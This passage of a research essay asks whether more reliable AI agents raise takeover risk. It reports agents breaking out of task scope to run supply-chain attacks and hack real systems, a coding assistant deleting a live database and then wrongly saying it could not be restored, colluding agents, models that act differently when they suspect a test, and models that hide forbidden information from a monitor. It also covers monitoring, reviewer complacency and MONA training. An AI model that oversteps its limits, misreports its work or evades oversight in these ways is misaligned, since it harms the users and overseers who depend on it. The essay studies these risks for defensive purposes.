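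AISI then built a simulation to see how often newer models would do such things. In September it reported that GPT-5.5 never completed an attack on software outside the scope of its task, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 29.2%. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) adds that Astra often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. Astra received an automated reply to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval, even after noting that the reply was probably automated.

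A rate of completed attacks combines willingness with skill:

completed attacks = share of runs with an attempt × share of attempts that succeed

As an invented example, suppose Astra and Sol had each attempted an attack in 30% of runs, with Sol completing one attempt in five and Astra nearly all of them. Sol would have succeeded in about 6% of runs and Astra in about 29%, even though Astra was no more willing to attack. AISI found that Astra carried out a range of unsanctioned activities at a higher rate than the older models, so it may well have been more willing too. But some of the increase could have come from Astra completing attacks that a worse agent would have botched, as premise 3 predicts.

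In OpenAI's own simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, by contrast, Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. The company's safety overview also describes Astra as less likely overall to violate security and safety restrictions. These results are compatible with AISI's because an agent can finish most coding tasks within the rules, and its average behaviour will mostly reflect those tasks. AISI drew on earlier incidents and, according to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, gave the model a summary of previous failed attempts. A model may break its limits less often than its predecessor in ordinary work but more often when the permitted routes have failed.

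Poor compliance also seems to have stopped a release. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it. The model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a WSJ report cited by Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI launched the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

### Bad tests, weak compliance or held goals?

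The simplest explanation of these cases is that people designed the tests badly. The programmer Simon Willison found AISI's incident "entirely unsurprising", noting that AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters (classifiers) that block hacking. AISI accepted that its design had partly enabled the behaviour, and said that faults in the set-up had sometimes led agents to believe wrongly that the task had no solution within its scope. In ExploitGym, many tasks did have no solution within their scope.

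Anthropic at first favoured a similar explanation for its own incidents. Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The prompt told them they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it on. In July, the company called these incidents closer to operational failures, because the models kept describing the real internet as part of a simulation. It later withdrew that explanation and now attributes the behaviour to recklessness in pursuing a task and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

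The company's experiments are better evidence than the models' own explanations. The worst incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. Researchers reran the model from points within that run and edited what it saw. When they made it clearer that the environment was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged the possible harm more often but kept attacking about as much. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A bad configuration explains how the model could reach real systems, but not why it kept attacking when it had clearer signs that they were real.

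Badly designed tests are also a reasonable guide to ordinary work, because companies will give agents impossible tasks, contradictory instructions and more access than they meant to. AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so the behaviour isn't confined to a few that went wrong. Still, every case here came from a test or a job on which the agent had met an obstacle, and several came from tests that asked it to hack something. We can't tell from them how often agents behave this way on routine work such as reconciling invoices.

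The second explanation is that agents became much better at finding another way to finish a task, while their tendency to stop at a limit didn't improve enough to match. Violations have become rarer on τ-bench, but its customer-service tasks seldom give an agent days to look for a way round the rules. This explanation fits Anthropic's finding that in every incident a model was pursuing the exercise it had been given. The company found no evidence of other goals. Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead significantly less often.

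If compliance is the problem, developers should be able to improve it without making agents less capable, and there are some signs that they can. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation, so they could behave differently on the real internet. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training its long-running model to remember them kept it aligned for longer. So at least some of that model's violations were lapses of memory, which are an ordinary kind of unreliability.

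The third and most alarming explanation is that agents are starting to hold goals nobody gave them. The best evidence for this is the Hugging Face attack, in which agents with different tasks pursued a passing score by means their instructions ruled out. Many gathered credentials with only a vague idea of how these would help. Some helped other agents in ways that set back their own tasks, and described this in their reasoning as altruism.

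Each of these facts has a less worrying explanation. A researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, so they may have mistaken one another's messages for instructions. Agents that thought they had already failed had little to lose by helping. The agents' shared aim across tasks was to pass, and an agent with only that aim has no obvious use for lasting control over anything after its work is scored. A commenter on one investigator's essay in Planned Obsolescence suggested that the agents were just trying very hard to complete the task, and that communicating and hiding information were useful ways to do it. The investigator, however, considered the incident a major warning shot.

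Weak compliance explains the most with the fewest assumptions, and bad test design explains why the weakness showed up where it did. But the evidence can't rule out that the agents held goals of their own. Wijk and colleagues didn't examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Anthropic was also assessing its own models, though it has agreed to let METR investigate independently. Much stronger evidence of such goals would be an aim that reappeared in unrelated jobs, with no obstacle or score to explain it.

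Premise 3 was therefore probably truer of the agents of 2025 than of the best agents at the end of 2026. Earlier models stayed inside their limits because they gave up easily. The newest ones still make mistakes, but in cybersecurity those mistakes often don't stop them, and people depend much more on isolation, monitoring and the models' tendency to obey. Making agents more reliable at tasks would add less danger in cybersecurity than it would have a year earlier. It could add more danger in projects that need months of sound judgement, where nobody has shown that present agents are reliable enough.

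### The harm that erratic agents do

Agents can also do serious damage without persistence. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding assistant. After he had told it to make no more changes, the assistant deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It then told him wrongly that the data couldn't be restored, but he was able to restore it. Replit's chief executive apologised and said that the company would keep development databases separate from live ones.

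A harmful project of 200 steps succeeds only if every step goes right, but a single wrong step can cause an accident like this. Suppose that one wrong step in 1,000 destroys something valuable. In a million ordinary jobs of 200 steps each, an agent with 97% step accuracy would cause about 6,000 such accidents, and one with 99% accuracy about 2,000. The improvement would prevent about 4,000 accidents, but it would also raise the success rate of harmful projects from 0.5% to 24%, if people catch half of the failed attempts and the agent retries after the rest.

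On these invented figures, the better agent causes fewer harmful incidents overall if ordinary jobs outnumber harmful projects by more than about 58 to one, as they surely do in most companies. For someone mainly worried about everyday losses, that is quite a strong reason to favour reliability work. But the comparison counts a deleted database and a deliberate catastrophe as one incident each, so it is little help to someone worried about takeover, because one successful takeover could do more harm than any number of accidents.

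Several of the 2026 cases combined both kinds of harm. Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for a fictional one and spent hours attacking it, downloading user data and deleting records. It would have done less harm if it had given up more easily or had checked whose system it was attacking. Anthropic's internal research model eventually identified its target as real and stopped at once. But it usually continued when researchers reran it from earlier points, so it may have stopped by chance. Making such an agent more consistent, without changing what it usually does, would have made the outcome worse.

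Unreliable agents also hinder the people trying to catch dangerous ones. Wijk and colleagues had six days on site to examine about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They spent roughly $400,000 worth of computing credits on agents to read them. One of these agents left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the investigators didn't realise this for some time. Another reported made-up differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about, and one described a plainly malicious act without making clear that it was malicious. Wijk and colleagues expect that other errors remain in their findings, but say they couldn't have carried out such an investigation in the time they had without these agents.

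## Are reliable agents easier to predict and supervise?

Premise 4 is that better prediction and supervision don't make up for the danger that reliability adds. Reliability makes some supervision much easier, mostly on short, frequent tasks. It helps much less with rare, serious misbehaviour. People also tend to watch an agent less and let it do more once it proves dependable.

### Failing on the same tasks

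Suppose two agents each do 1,000 billing jobs a month and fail at about 100 of them. Agent A always fails on invoices in foreign currencies, which make up a tenth of the work, while Agent B has a 10% chance of failing on any job. The company's one clerk has time to check 100 jobs a month. If she checks A's foreign invoices, she finds every failure. Whichever 100 of B's jobs she checks, she can expect to find about ten failures, and about 90 bad invoices go out to customers. The company could also stop giving A foreign invoices, and then A wouldn't fail at all.

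Repeatable failures are also easier to investigate. An engineer who suspects a cause can change it and rerun A once or twice to see whether the failure goes away. But if an agent fails at random half the time and a repair would halve that rate, the engineer would need about 58 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level. If each run takes hours, many engineers will guess whether the repair worked instead of testing it.

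Inconsistency can also be a security problem. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), submitted to the US government, describes a hypothetical airline agent that approves a refund in three of five identical attempts. Such an agent enforces no policy, because a customer who is refused can ask again.

A well-calibrated agent could ask for help when it is likely to fail, but only if it is less confident on the jobs it is about to get wrong. An agent that gets 90% of its jobs right and reports 90% confidence in every one is perfectly calibrated, yet nobody can tell from its confidence which jobs to check. If the 100 jobs it was least sure of included 80 of its 100 failures, the clerk could catch those 80 by checking only those 100 jobs, without knowing anything about foreign currencies.

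Engineers in dangerous industries have long valued this predictability. Aviation regulators require flight-critical software to be deterministic, so that the same inputs always produce the same behaviour, and nuclear regulators model thousands of ways a reactor could fail. Rabanser and colleagues take from these industries the principle that predictable failures are better than unpredictable ones, even if the unpredictable ones are rarer. The principle makes most sense when the operator can prepare for the expected failure or prevent it, such as by installing a backup or avoiding the conditions that cause it.

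### Predicting success before an agent starts

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) proposes making AI predictability its own research field and prioritising it over performance. Its opening example compares six self-driving systems with the same average score, 62.5%. One does badly mainly on winding roads and another mainly in fog, so passengers could check the route or the weather before deciding whether to go. Two others have failures scattered across every combination of bends and fog. The paper argues that the predictable systems are better.

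It measures unpredictability by the smallest average error that any predictor can achieve within a given budget of data and computing power. For a job that an agent either completes (1) or fails (0), the error can be

prediction error = (predicted chance of success − outcome)²

Suppose an agent has a 70% chance of success on every job. The best prediction is always 0.7, and its average squared error is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, which more data can't reduce. If another agent always succeeds on the same 70% of jobs and always fails on the rest, a predictor that learns which jobs are which has an error of zero. Greater consistency therefore reduces the error that even the best predictor can't avoid. The remaining error depends on how well the predictor learns which jobs the agent fails, and that pattern may be complicated.

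Once they have a predictor, operators can work out the agent's validity envelope. This is the largest set of situations in which the agent's average result is good enough and the predictor's average error is small enough:

average result ≥ ω

average prediction error ≤ σ

The operators choose ω and σ, and use the agent only inside the envelope.

The paper describes a test of this idea with four versions of GPT-3, an early language model, on tidying up data. Researchers trained a small separate model, an assessor, to predict from the details of each job whether GPT-3 would get it right. They rejected every job with a predicted chance of success below 1%. This avoided 46% of the failures and lost only 1.5% of the correct answers, so the share of accepted jobs that GPT-3 got right rose from 55.2% to 69.2%. GPT-3's own confidence predicted success slightly better than the assessor did, but the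 researchers had to run GPT-3 to get it.

This is good evidence that operators can predict failures on short, common jobs. But an assessor learns from many past failures, and nobody has a large collection of attempted takeovers to train one on. The paper also warns that asking a system to predict its own performance can give it conflicting aims. If an agent wanted to do something its operators would forbid, it would have a reason to mislead them about what it was likely to do.

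A system that always fails is perfectly predictable, according to the paper, so operators have to weigh predictability against usefulness. In a competition that gave agents simulated animal-intelligence tests, the entry Sparklemotion was more accurate than Juohmaru but much harder to predict. Someone who could choose which tasks to attempt might reasonably prefer Juohmaru.

### Rare failures need a great many tests

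An agent may misbehave so rarely that testers never see it happen. If it has a chance p of serious failure on each run, and the runs are independent, its chance of getting through n runs without one is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% gives the usual 95% upper bound on p after a clean record:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

After 300 runs without a failure, testers can be confident only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 100. They need about 30,000 such runs to show that it is below 1 in 10,000, and an agent with that rate would still fail about 100 times in a million uses.

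Long tasks make such testing expensive. At the median cost and duration of GPT-6.2 Astra's successful runs on AISI's simulated company network, 30,000 runs would cost about $5 million and take 53 years of running time, although a developer could do many at once. A large AI company could afford this, but it would have to repeat the tests on its next model. Princeton University notes in its submission that developers update their models frequently and that any update can change a model's reliability.

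Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA made a similar argument about aircraft software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). US aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the 3/n rule, showing that a single program meets this target would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

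Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached much the same conclusion that year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They asked what someone who starts with no idea of a program's failure rate should expect after a clean record. In a simple version of their calculation, every failure rate is equally likely at the start, and then

chance of m more clean runs = (n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

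After 30,000 clean runs, the chance that the next 30,000 are also clean is about one half, and the chance that the next million are clean is about 3%.

Consistency makes testing harder in one respect. If an agent does the same thing every time it gets the same task, running 1,000 tasks 30 times each gives only 1,000 independent results, so the upper bound is about 3 in 1,000. To get 30,000 independent results, testers need 30,000 different tasks that resemble the ones the agent will get in use.

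But testers can choose which situations to test. Suppose an agent always breaks its limits when every permitted route has failed, which happens in one job out of 10,000. A tester who thinks of this situation can set it up and see the failure in a single run. If the agent broke its limits at random and just as rarely, the tester would have no such situation to set up. Consistency therefore makes the failure much easier to find, provided somebody thinks of the right situation beforehand. AISI targeted its testing in this way when it based a simulation on its own earlier incidents.

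Operators can also accept a higher failure rate if they can undo the damage, for example by restoring a database from a backup. This doesn't help with takeover, which by definition would be lasting.

### Agents that recognise tests

All these calculations assume that agents behave in use as they do in tests. In 2025, researchers found that leading models could tell records of tests from records of real use much better than chance, though not as well as people could. The International AI Safety Report of 2026 says it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. In experiments OpenAI and Apollo Research published in 2025, models broke rules covertly much less often after being trained not to, but they also mentioned more often in their reasoning that they might be in a test. The researchers found evidence that suspecting a test made the models behave better, so some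 of the improvement may disappear in ordinary use.

In Anthropic's 2026 incidents, Claude models made the opposite mistake and treated the real internet as part of a simulation. An agent can therefore behave differently in tests and in use without planning to deceive anyone.

If an agent did have such a plan, making it more reliable could help it carry the plan out. Suppose an agent misbehaves whenever it thinks nobody is testing it. If it recognises 90% of tests, its chance of getting through 50 tests without misbehaving is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. If it recognises 99.9%, the chance is about 95%. No study shows that ordinary reliability work improves agents' ability to recognise tests, but such work does aim to make them better at noticing details and remembering them during long runs.

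To get around the problem, developers can build tests from records of real work, which are harder to distinguish from actual use, and monitor agents in use, as OpenAI does with its long-running model. Researchers have also tried suppressing the activity inside a model that accompanies its recognition of a test. In some cases the model then behaved worse, which revealed something the ordinary tests had missed. All these methods work better on a consistent agent, because a difference between its behaviour in two settings is unlikely to be chance. An erratic agent may also recognise tests, but its random failures would make such a difference harder to see.

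### Copies that fail together

A company may run thousands of copies of an agent at once. Suppose 1,000 copies each do one job of the same kind, and the agent fails on 1% of jobs overall. If the failures are random and independent, about ten copies fail, and almost never more than 25. If the agent is perfectly consistent and the 1% consists of particular kinds of job, usually no copies fail, but one time in a hundred all 1,000 do. The average number of failures is ten in both cases.

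Voting among copies of an agent also helps less when the copies share failures. If three copies each have an independent 10% chance of choosing the wrong action, a majority chooses it only 2.8% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, as often as a single copy.

Engineers have tried to avoid shared failures by having several teams write the same program separately. In 1986, the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 programs that students at two universities had written independently from one specification. Across a million test cases, the programs failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, partly because some parts of the problem were hard for everyone. Copies of one AI model have much more in common than those programs did. If a developer uses one copy to monitor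 another, the monitor may well overlook whatever the agent overlooked, which is a reason to build monitors on different models.

Erratic agents can also fail together. Princeton University's submission describes how agents can accept another agent's faulty output and build on it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face influenced each other in a similar way.

When all the copies of an agent fail at once, people are more likely to notice, and one repair fixes every copy. A company can also start with ten copies and add the rest only if those do well, so shared failures are fairly manageable in everyday work. They are less manageable if the first failure does lasting harm, or if the copies behave well until there are many of them. Only some of the agents that were in contact joined the attack on Hugging Face. If they had been more consistent with one another, probably nearly all or almost none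 would have joined, depending on what such agents usually do.

### People stop watching

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that designers automate a process because they consider the operator unreliable, then leave that operator to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. But people can't concentrate for much more than half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. They also lose the skills they would need to take over, because the machine now does the work they used to practise on. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

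Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested how well people monitor automation when its reliability is constant and when it varies. In four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation, forty people steered and managed the fuel by hand while software monitored the gauges and corrected most malfunctions. The participants had to catch the ones it missed. The share of malfunctions the software caught stayed high or stayed low for some participants, and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others.

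*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) gives more detail on what appears to be an early version of the experiment, with 24 people. Every ten minutes included 16 malfunctions, and the software caught 14 of them at the high setting and nine at the low one. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the drifting pointer and press a key. The researchers had told the participants that the automation was imperfect and that they had to supervise it.

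In the 1993 experiment, people caught about 82% of the malfunctions their software missed when its detection rate varied, but about 33% when the rate was constant. The difference appeared after roughly 20 minutes. According to the 1992 report, whether the constant rate was high or low had no significant effect, which surprised the researchers. People seem to have relaxed because the software was predictable, even when it missed nearly half of the malfunctions. This complicates the case for reliability, because consistency is what makes an agent predictable.

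Better software can even leave more malfunctions undetected, because people miss a larger share of the ones it misses. Software that alternated between the settings missed about 28% of malfunctions on average, and people missed 18% of those, so about 5% got past both. Software that stayed at the high setting missed only 12.5%, but people missed about 67% of those, so about 8% got past both.

When watching the gauges was the participants' only task, they caught failures very efficiently whether or not the software's reliability varied. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of such studies, also finds that complacency occurs when other tasks compete for the operator's attention. According to the review, both experts and beginners are prone to it, and simple practice doesn't cure it. A company could give a supervisor no other duties, but it would then save less money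 by using the agent. Bainbridge's half-hour limit might also become the bigger problem, because a supervisor of a good agent might wait weeks for something to go wrong, compared with a few minutes in the simulation.

There is less evidence about how people supervise AI agents, and it is more mixed. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* reports that people's judgments of a question's difficulty predict quite well whether a language model will get it wrong, but that people make poor use of these judgments when they look for errors. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic studied users of its coding agent. New users let it work without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may have stopped approving routine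 actions and started to intervene when something looked wrong, which could be better supervision. The study doesn't show how many of the agent's mistakes either group missed.

How much reviewers' complacency matters depends on which failures the repairs prevent. Suppose a repair cuts an agent's slips from 10% of jobs to 1%, and its reviewers, who used to catch 80% of problems, now catch 33%. Uncaught slips fall from 2% of jobs to about 0.7%. Now suppose the agent also does something deliberately harmful in one job out of 10,000, and the repair doesn't change this. Because reviewers catch fewer problems, uncaught harmful acts rise from 20 to 67 per million jobs. A company that counts only its total losses might see an improvement even though the deliberate harm that worries takeover researchers gets past reviewers more than three times as often.

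Operators could keep reviewers alert by planting mistakes for them to find. Airports do this by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. Operators could also measure how many of the planted mistakes reviewers catch, to learn whether supervision has kept up with their agents.

### Why reliable isn't the same as safe

Leveson has long argued that engineers confuse reliability with safety. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she treats a component as reliable if it does what its specification requires, and a system as safe if it avoids unacceptable losses. A system can be unsafe even if all its parts are reliable, and safe even if some are not.

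One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. The probable cause was that sensors in the legs produced a brief signal when the legs unfolded, and the software treated this as touchdown and shut off the engines while the craft was still in the air. The sensors behaved normally, and the software met its requirements, which did not include ignoring that signal. Making either one more reliable would have made the same mistake more likely.

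The same thing could happen to the company that is moving its billing system. One agent copies the invoices, another checks the copies with the tests it was given, and a third deletes the old database when the tests pass. If the tests don't count the invoices, each agent can do its job perfectly and the company can still lose a tenth of them. Making any one agent more consistent wouldn't help. An agent that stopped too often to ask whether it should delete the database would be less reliable at its task, but it might prevent the loss.

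The car industry's SOTIF standard covers cases where every component works as designed but the vehicle still does something unsafe. Princeton University's submission recommends adapting it for AI agents. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals its user never intended. They exclude safety from their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would have an excellent average.

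Their definition of reliability still includes compliance, which ordinary engineering definitions would cover only if the specification included the limits. Supervisors benefit directly when an agent becomes more compliant, because they have less to catch. If it only gets better at finishing tasks, they benefit mainly when people want those tasks finished.

### What people do with a more dependable agent

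Rabanser and colleagues recommend stricter reliability requirements for more autonomous agents. An inconsistent suggestion from a coding assistant is mostly a nuisance if a programmer reviews it before using it. But if an agent pays refunds or manages a database without review, nobody can catch its mistakes before they take effect. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may therefore be useful as an assistant but unacceptable for unsupervised work.

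According to Princeton University's submission, agents will probably need success rates between 99.9% and 99.999% for autonomous work in areas such as critical infrastructure, and no agent came close in March 2026. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating 99.999% would take about 300,000 runs without a failure. The requirement is sensible, but it gives companies a reason to grant an agent more control whenever it becomes more reliable. Rabanser and colleagues warn that companies could use good reliability scores to justify deploying agents too early.

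Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, argue that the risks to people grow as they cede control. They rank AI systems on five levels. At the lowest, a model's output has no effect on what the program does next, and at the highest, an agent writes and runs its own code. They would stop short of full autonomy, where agents can write and run code beyond limits set in advance. They list inconsistency among the risks and expect it to get worse as agents take more steps without human guidance. But they point out that people are more likely to trust a system wrongly when it is right most of the time.

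Mitchell and colleagues give an example from 1980, when US computers falsely reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were approaching. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and discovered the error. The example supports keeping independent checks, even on systems that are usually right. They base their wider argument on sorting the claimed benefits and risks of agents by the values they affect, and they don't measure how much harm occurs at each level of autonomy. Many people now use agents daily to write and run code, so the practical question is often how tightly to limit those agents.

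In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports how it tested the model, Anthropic calls the model "the best-aligned model that we have released to date", by a significant margin and on essentially every dimension it can measure. But Anthropic also says that the model probably poses "the greatest alignment-related risk of any model we have released to date" (quoted in *excerpts and notes on mythos model card*).

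According to the Institute for Security and Technology, Anthropic explains this by comparing Mythos Preview to an experienced mountain guide. A careful expert can put clients in more danger than a careless beginner, because people hire the expert for harder climbs. In a separate risk report, Anthropic says that it uses Mythos Preview more autonomously than any earlier model. It also says that the model's skill makes it better at working around restrictions, and that the model sometimes takes worrying actions to get past obstacles.

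The same reasoning works as a rough formula:

expected harm = jobs × chance of misbehaving × chance that nobody stops it × damage done

Suppose a new agent misbehaves half as often as the old one, but the company gives it three times as many jobs and reviewers become twice as likely to miss a problem. Expected harm then triples, even if each incident does no more damage than before. These numbers are invented, and Anthropic hasn't published the corresponding figures for Mythos Preview. Anthropic's statement is also about skill and alignment in general, so it doesn't show what reliability work alone would do.

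thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, expects most of these factors to move in the wrong direction. A more capable model will probably get more responsibility, more complex work and less active supervision. The post adds that a model this capable would look well aligned whether or not it was, since it has every incentive to and knows how. If so, the measurements that persuade people to hand over more work are less informative about the models that receive it.

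Later models won't necessarily behave better, either. According to Anthropic, the newer Claude Mythos 5 did slightly worse than Mythos Preview in tests of behaviour and still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions. A company that gave Mythos 5 more freedom because Mythos Preview had done well would have wrongly assumed that the newer model behaved better.

A company could keep the full safety benefit of a more reliable agent by leaving the agent's permissions, workload and reviewers unchanged. It would have fewer accidents and better records of the remaining ones, and its supervisors would have more time for each problem. But most of the savings from a reliable agent come from employing fewer reviewers and giving the agent more work, so without these changes the company would give up much of what it paid for.

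## Can reliability be improved without strengthening long-range pursuit of goals?

A developer can make a billing agent more reliable by training the model to keep going when something fails, training it to recognise when it is likely to be wrong, or changing the software around it without changing the model. Any of these might raise the share of migrations that succeed, but they may not add equally to the agent's ability to pursue a goal nobody wanted. Rewarding final results probably adds the most, and teaching an agent to stop and ask probably adds very little. However, the experiments mostly measured whether agents succeeded or cheated, so much of this comparison is based on argument rather than measurement.

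### Rewarding the final result

The most direct method is to give a model long tasks, score the result at the end, and make the actions from high-scoring attempts more likely. In this kind of reinforcement learning, training values an action by everything that follows it:

value of an action = reward now + γ × next reward + γ² × the reward after that + …

The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. If γ is close to 1, an action with no immediate reward can still have a high value because it leads to a good score later. A model can therefore learn habits that are useful on long jobs, such as restoring a backup or rereading an old log.

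An agent can also learn to get round permission checks. Suppose it finishes a migration 60% of the time when it asks the operator, because the operator sometimes refuses, and 90% of the time when it gets round the check. If only a finished migration earns a reward, training favours getting round the check.

In *MONA* (2025), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind produced small versions of this problem. In one, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. It earned rewards for writing correct tests, whether or not they covered the whole problem, and for passing them. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write correct but trivial tests. Its measured score was high, but its programs did badly on better tests that the researchers had withheld.

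In the other, the model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decide on the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right decision perfectly, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The model learned to convey nationality through its tone, describing a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an English applicant's identical finances more doubtfully. A monitor that penalised any mention of nationality found almost nothing.

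These tasks had only two steps, and in the coding task the researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training would have something to improve. The experiments show that rewarding later results can teach a model to prepare a cheat in advance, but not that the model acquires a goal it would carry into another job.

### Rewarding each step by judgement

MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, is the alternative that Farquhar and colleagues propose. Training ignores all later rewards, and an overseer supplies the foresight by judging how useful each step looks for the rest of the task:

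value of an action = reward now + overseer's approval

In the billing example, the overseer might score asking permission at 0.7 and bypassing the check at 0.1. The agent then learns to ask, even though it finishes fewer migrations that way. It can still learn to carry out a long plan, as long as the overseer can see why each step helps.

Both methods used exactly the same rewards in the coding and loan tasks, but under MONA the reward for the second step didn't influence how the model learned the first. The MONA models wrote better tests and scored higher on held-out tests. In the loan task, they did about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing an applicant's nationality didn't affect their decisions.

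In a third experiment, a simple simulated agent on a grid was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the run when it detected a box going in. The agent could collect the reward twice by first pushing one box in front of the camera to block its view, then getting both boxes into the hole. Agents learned this trick when they were trained to optimize further ahead, but not when they were trained to optimize only one step ahead.

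The same experiment shows one drawback of MONA. Adding random errors to the overseer's approval made the one-step agents do the job less consistently. Having the agents look further ahead restored their performance but also made the camera trick more likely.

Farquhar and colleagues also expect MONA to perform worse on tasks where people don't understand the best plan. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that experts took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer would have given the move a low score, so a MONA agent would probably never learn it. For the same reason, the agent might not learn an unusual but effective way to recover from an error.

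The overseer also has to judge the step without seeing what it leads to. In a variant of the loan task, the researchers based approval on the decision a second, fixed model made after reading the rewritten text. The cheating returned, because the first model learned to influence the second through its tone. A developer under pressure to improve results may be tempted to base approval on outcomes in a similar way, since outcomes are usually easier to score than plans.

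MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step or remove aims that a model acquired in other training. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using it on the systems of early 2025, which they thought people could still monitor and correct. The 2026 attack on Hugging Face casts some doubt on that assumption.

### Teaching a model to know when it is wrong

A developer can also train a model to find its own errors. According to the post *Human-like metacognitive skills will reduce LLM slop and aid alignment and capabilities*, the *Double-Checker* study by Liu and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning models often repeat a mistake when they criticise their own work. Modest training on critiques, followed by rounds of revision, produced large gains on difficult mathematics problems. Prompting alone is less dependable. The post also describes work by Kargupta and colleagues (2025) in which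 steering models towards a useful way of thinking backfired almost as often as it helped.

This skill, like other kinds of error recovery, should help with long harmful projects as much as with useful ones. The mathematics results don't test that directly, but a developer would probably struggle to confine the skill to harmless work.

Calibration is more flexible, because its effect depends on what the agent does when it is unsure. Suppose an agent gets 1% of its steps wrong, and flags 90% of those errors and 5% of its correct steps. If a person reviews and corrects every flagged step, only one step in 1,000 goes wrong unnoticed, and the 50% horizon rises from about 69 steps to about 693. But the agent stops for help roughly every 17 steps, so it can't get far with a project that the person would object to. If the agent instead resolved the flagged steps itself, as accurately as the person,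 it would have the same 693-step horizon without human help.

A developer therefore has to train the agent both to recognize when it is unsure and to stop when it is, and training for correct answers may work against this. According to the post, *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning models were often worse than ordinary ones at declining to answer or asking for clarification. Some expressed uncertainty while reasoning and then gave a confident answer.

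When we ask agents for their confidence also matters. Rabanser and colleagues asked only after the agents had finished a task. Answers given then are enough to decide which refunds a clerk should review, but they come too late to stop an agent from deleting the wrong table.

### Training an agent to stay within its limits

Compliance training should weaken the pursuit of unwanted goals most directly, because it makes the agent give up some routes to its target. In one encouraging example, OpenAI trained a model to better remember its instructions, which kept it aligned for longer. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that developers deliberately trained for calibration and compliance, which would explain why both improved while consistency barely did.

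However, a developer can penalise only the violations that somebody detects. In the loan experiment, the trained model looked compliant to the monitor while its decisions depended on the forbidden information. Farquhar and colleagues warn that penalties from a weak monitor can teach an agent to evade it. Their results support this less clearly than one might expect, because in one run they accidentally reversed the sign of the penalty, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model still encoded the nationality in its tone without mentioning it. They think Gemini already tended to avoid discussing nationality. The reward for good decisions seems to have caused the violation, and that tendency hid it.

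Penalties for breaking limits may therefore do little good if the final result still earns more when the agent breaks them.

### Checks outside the model

Ordinary software, such as a script that counts invoices, can check an agent's work without further training. The strongest check of this kind is formal verification, in which a program proves mathematically that code meets a written specification for every possible input. It works much better for narrow properties, such as "this conversion never drops a row", than for vague ones, such as "this migration harms nobody".

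Outside checks can make a company's system more dependable, but how much they extend what an agent can do depends on what they test. A script that checks the agent's result and sends it back to try again after a failure helps with any project whose result the script can verify. A gate that refuses every connection to an unapproved server instead restricts where the agent can connect, which makes stealing records harder however persistent the agent is.

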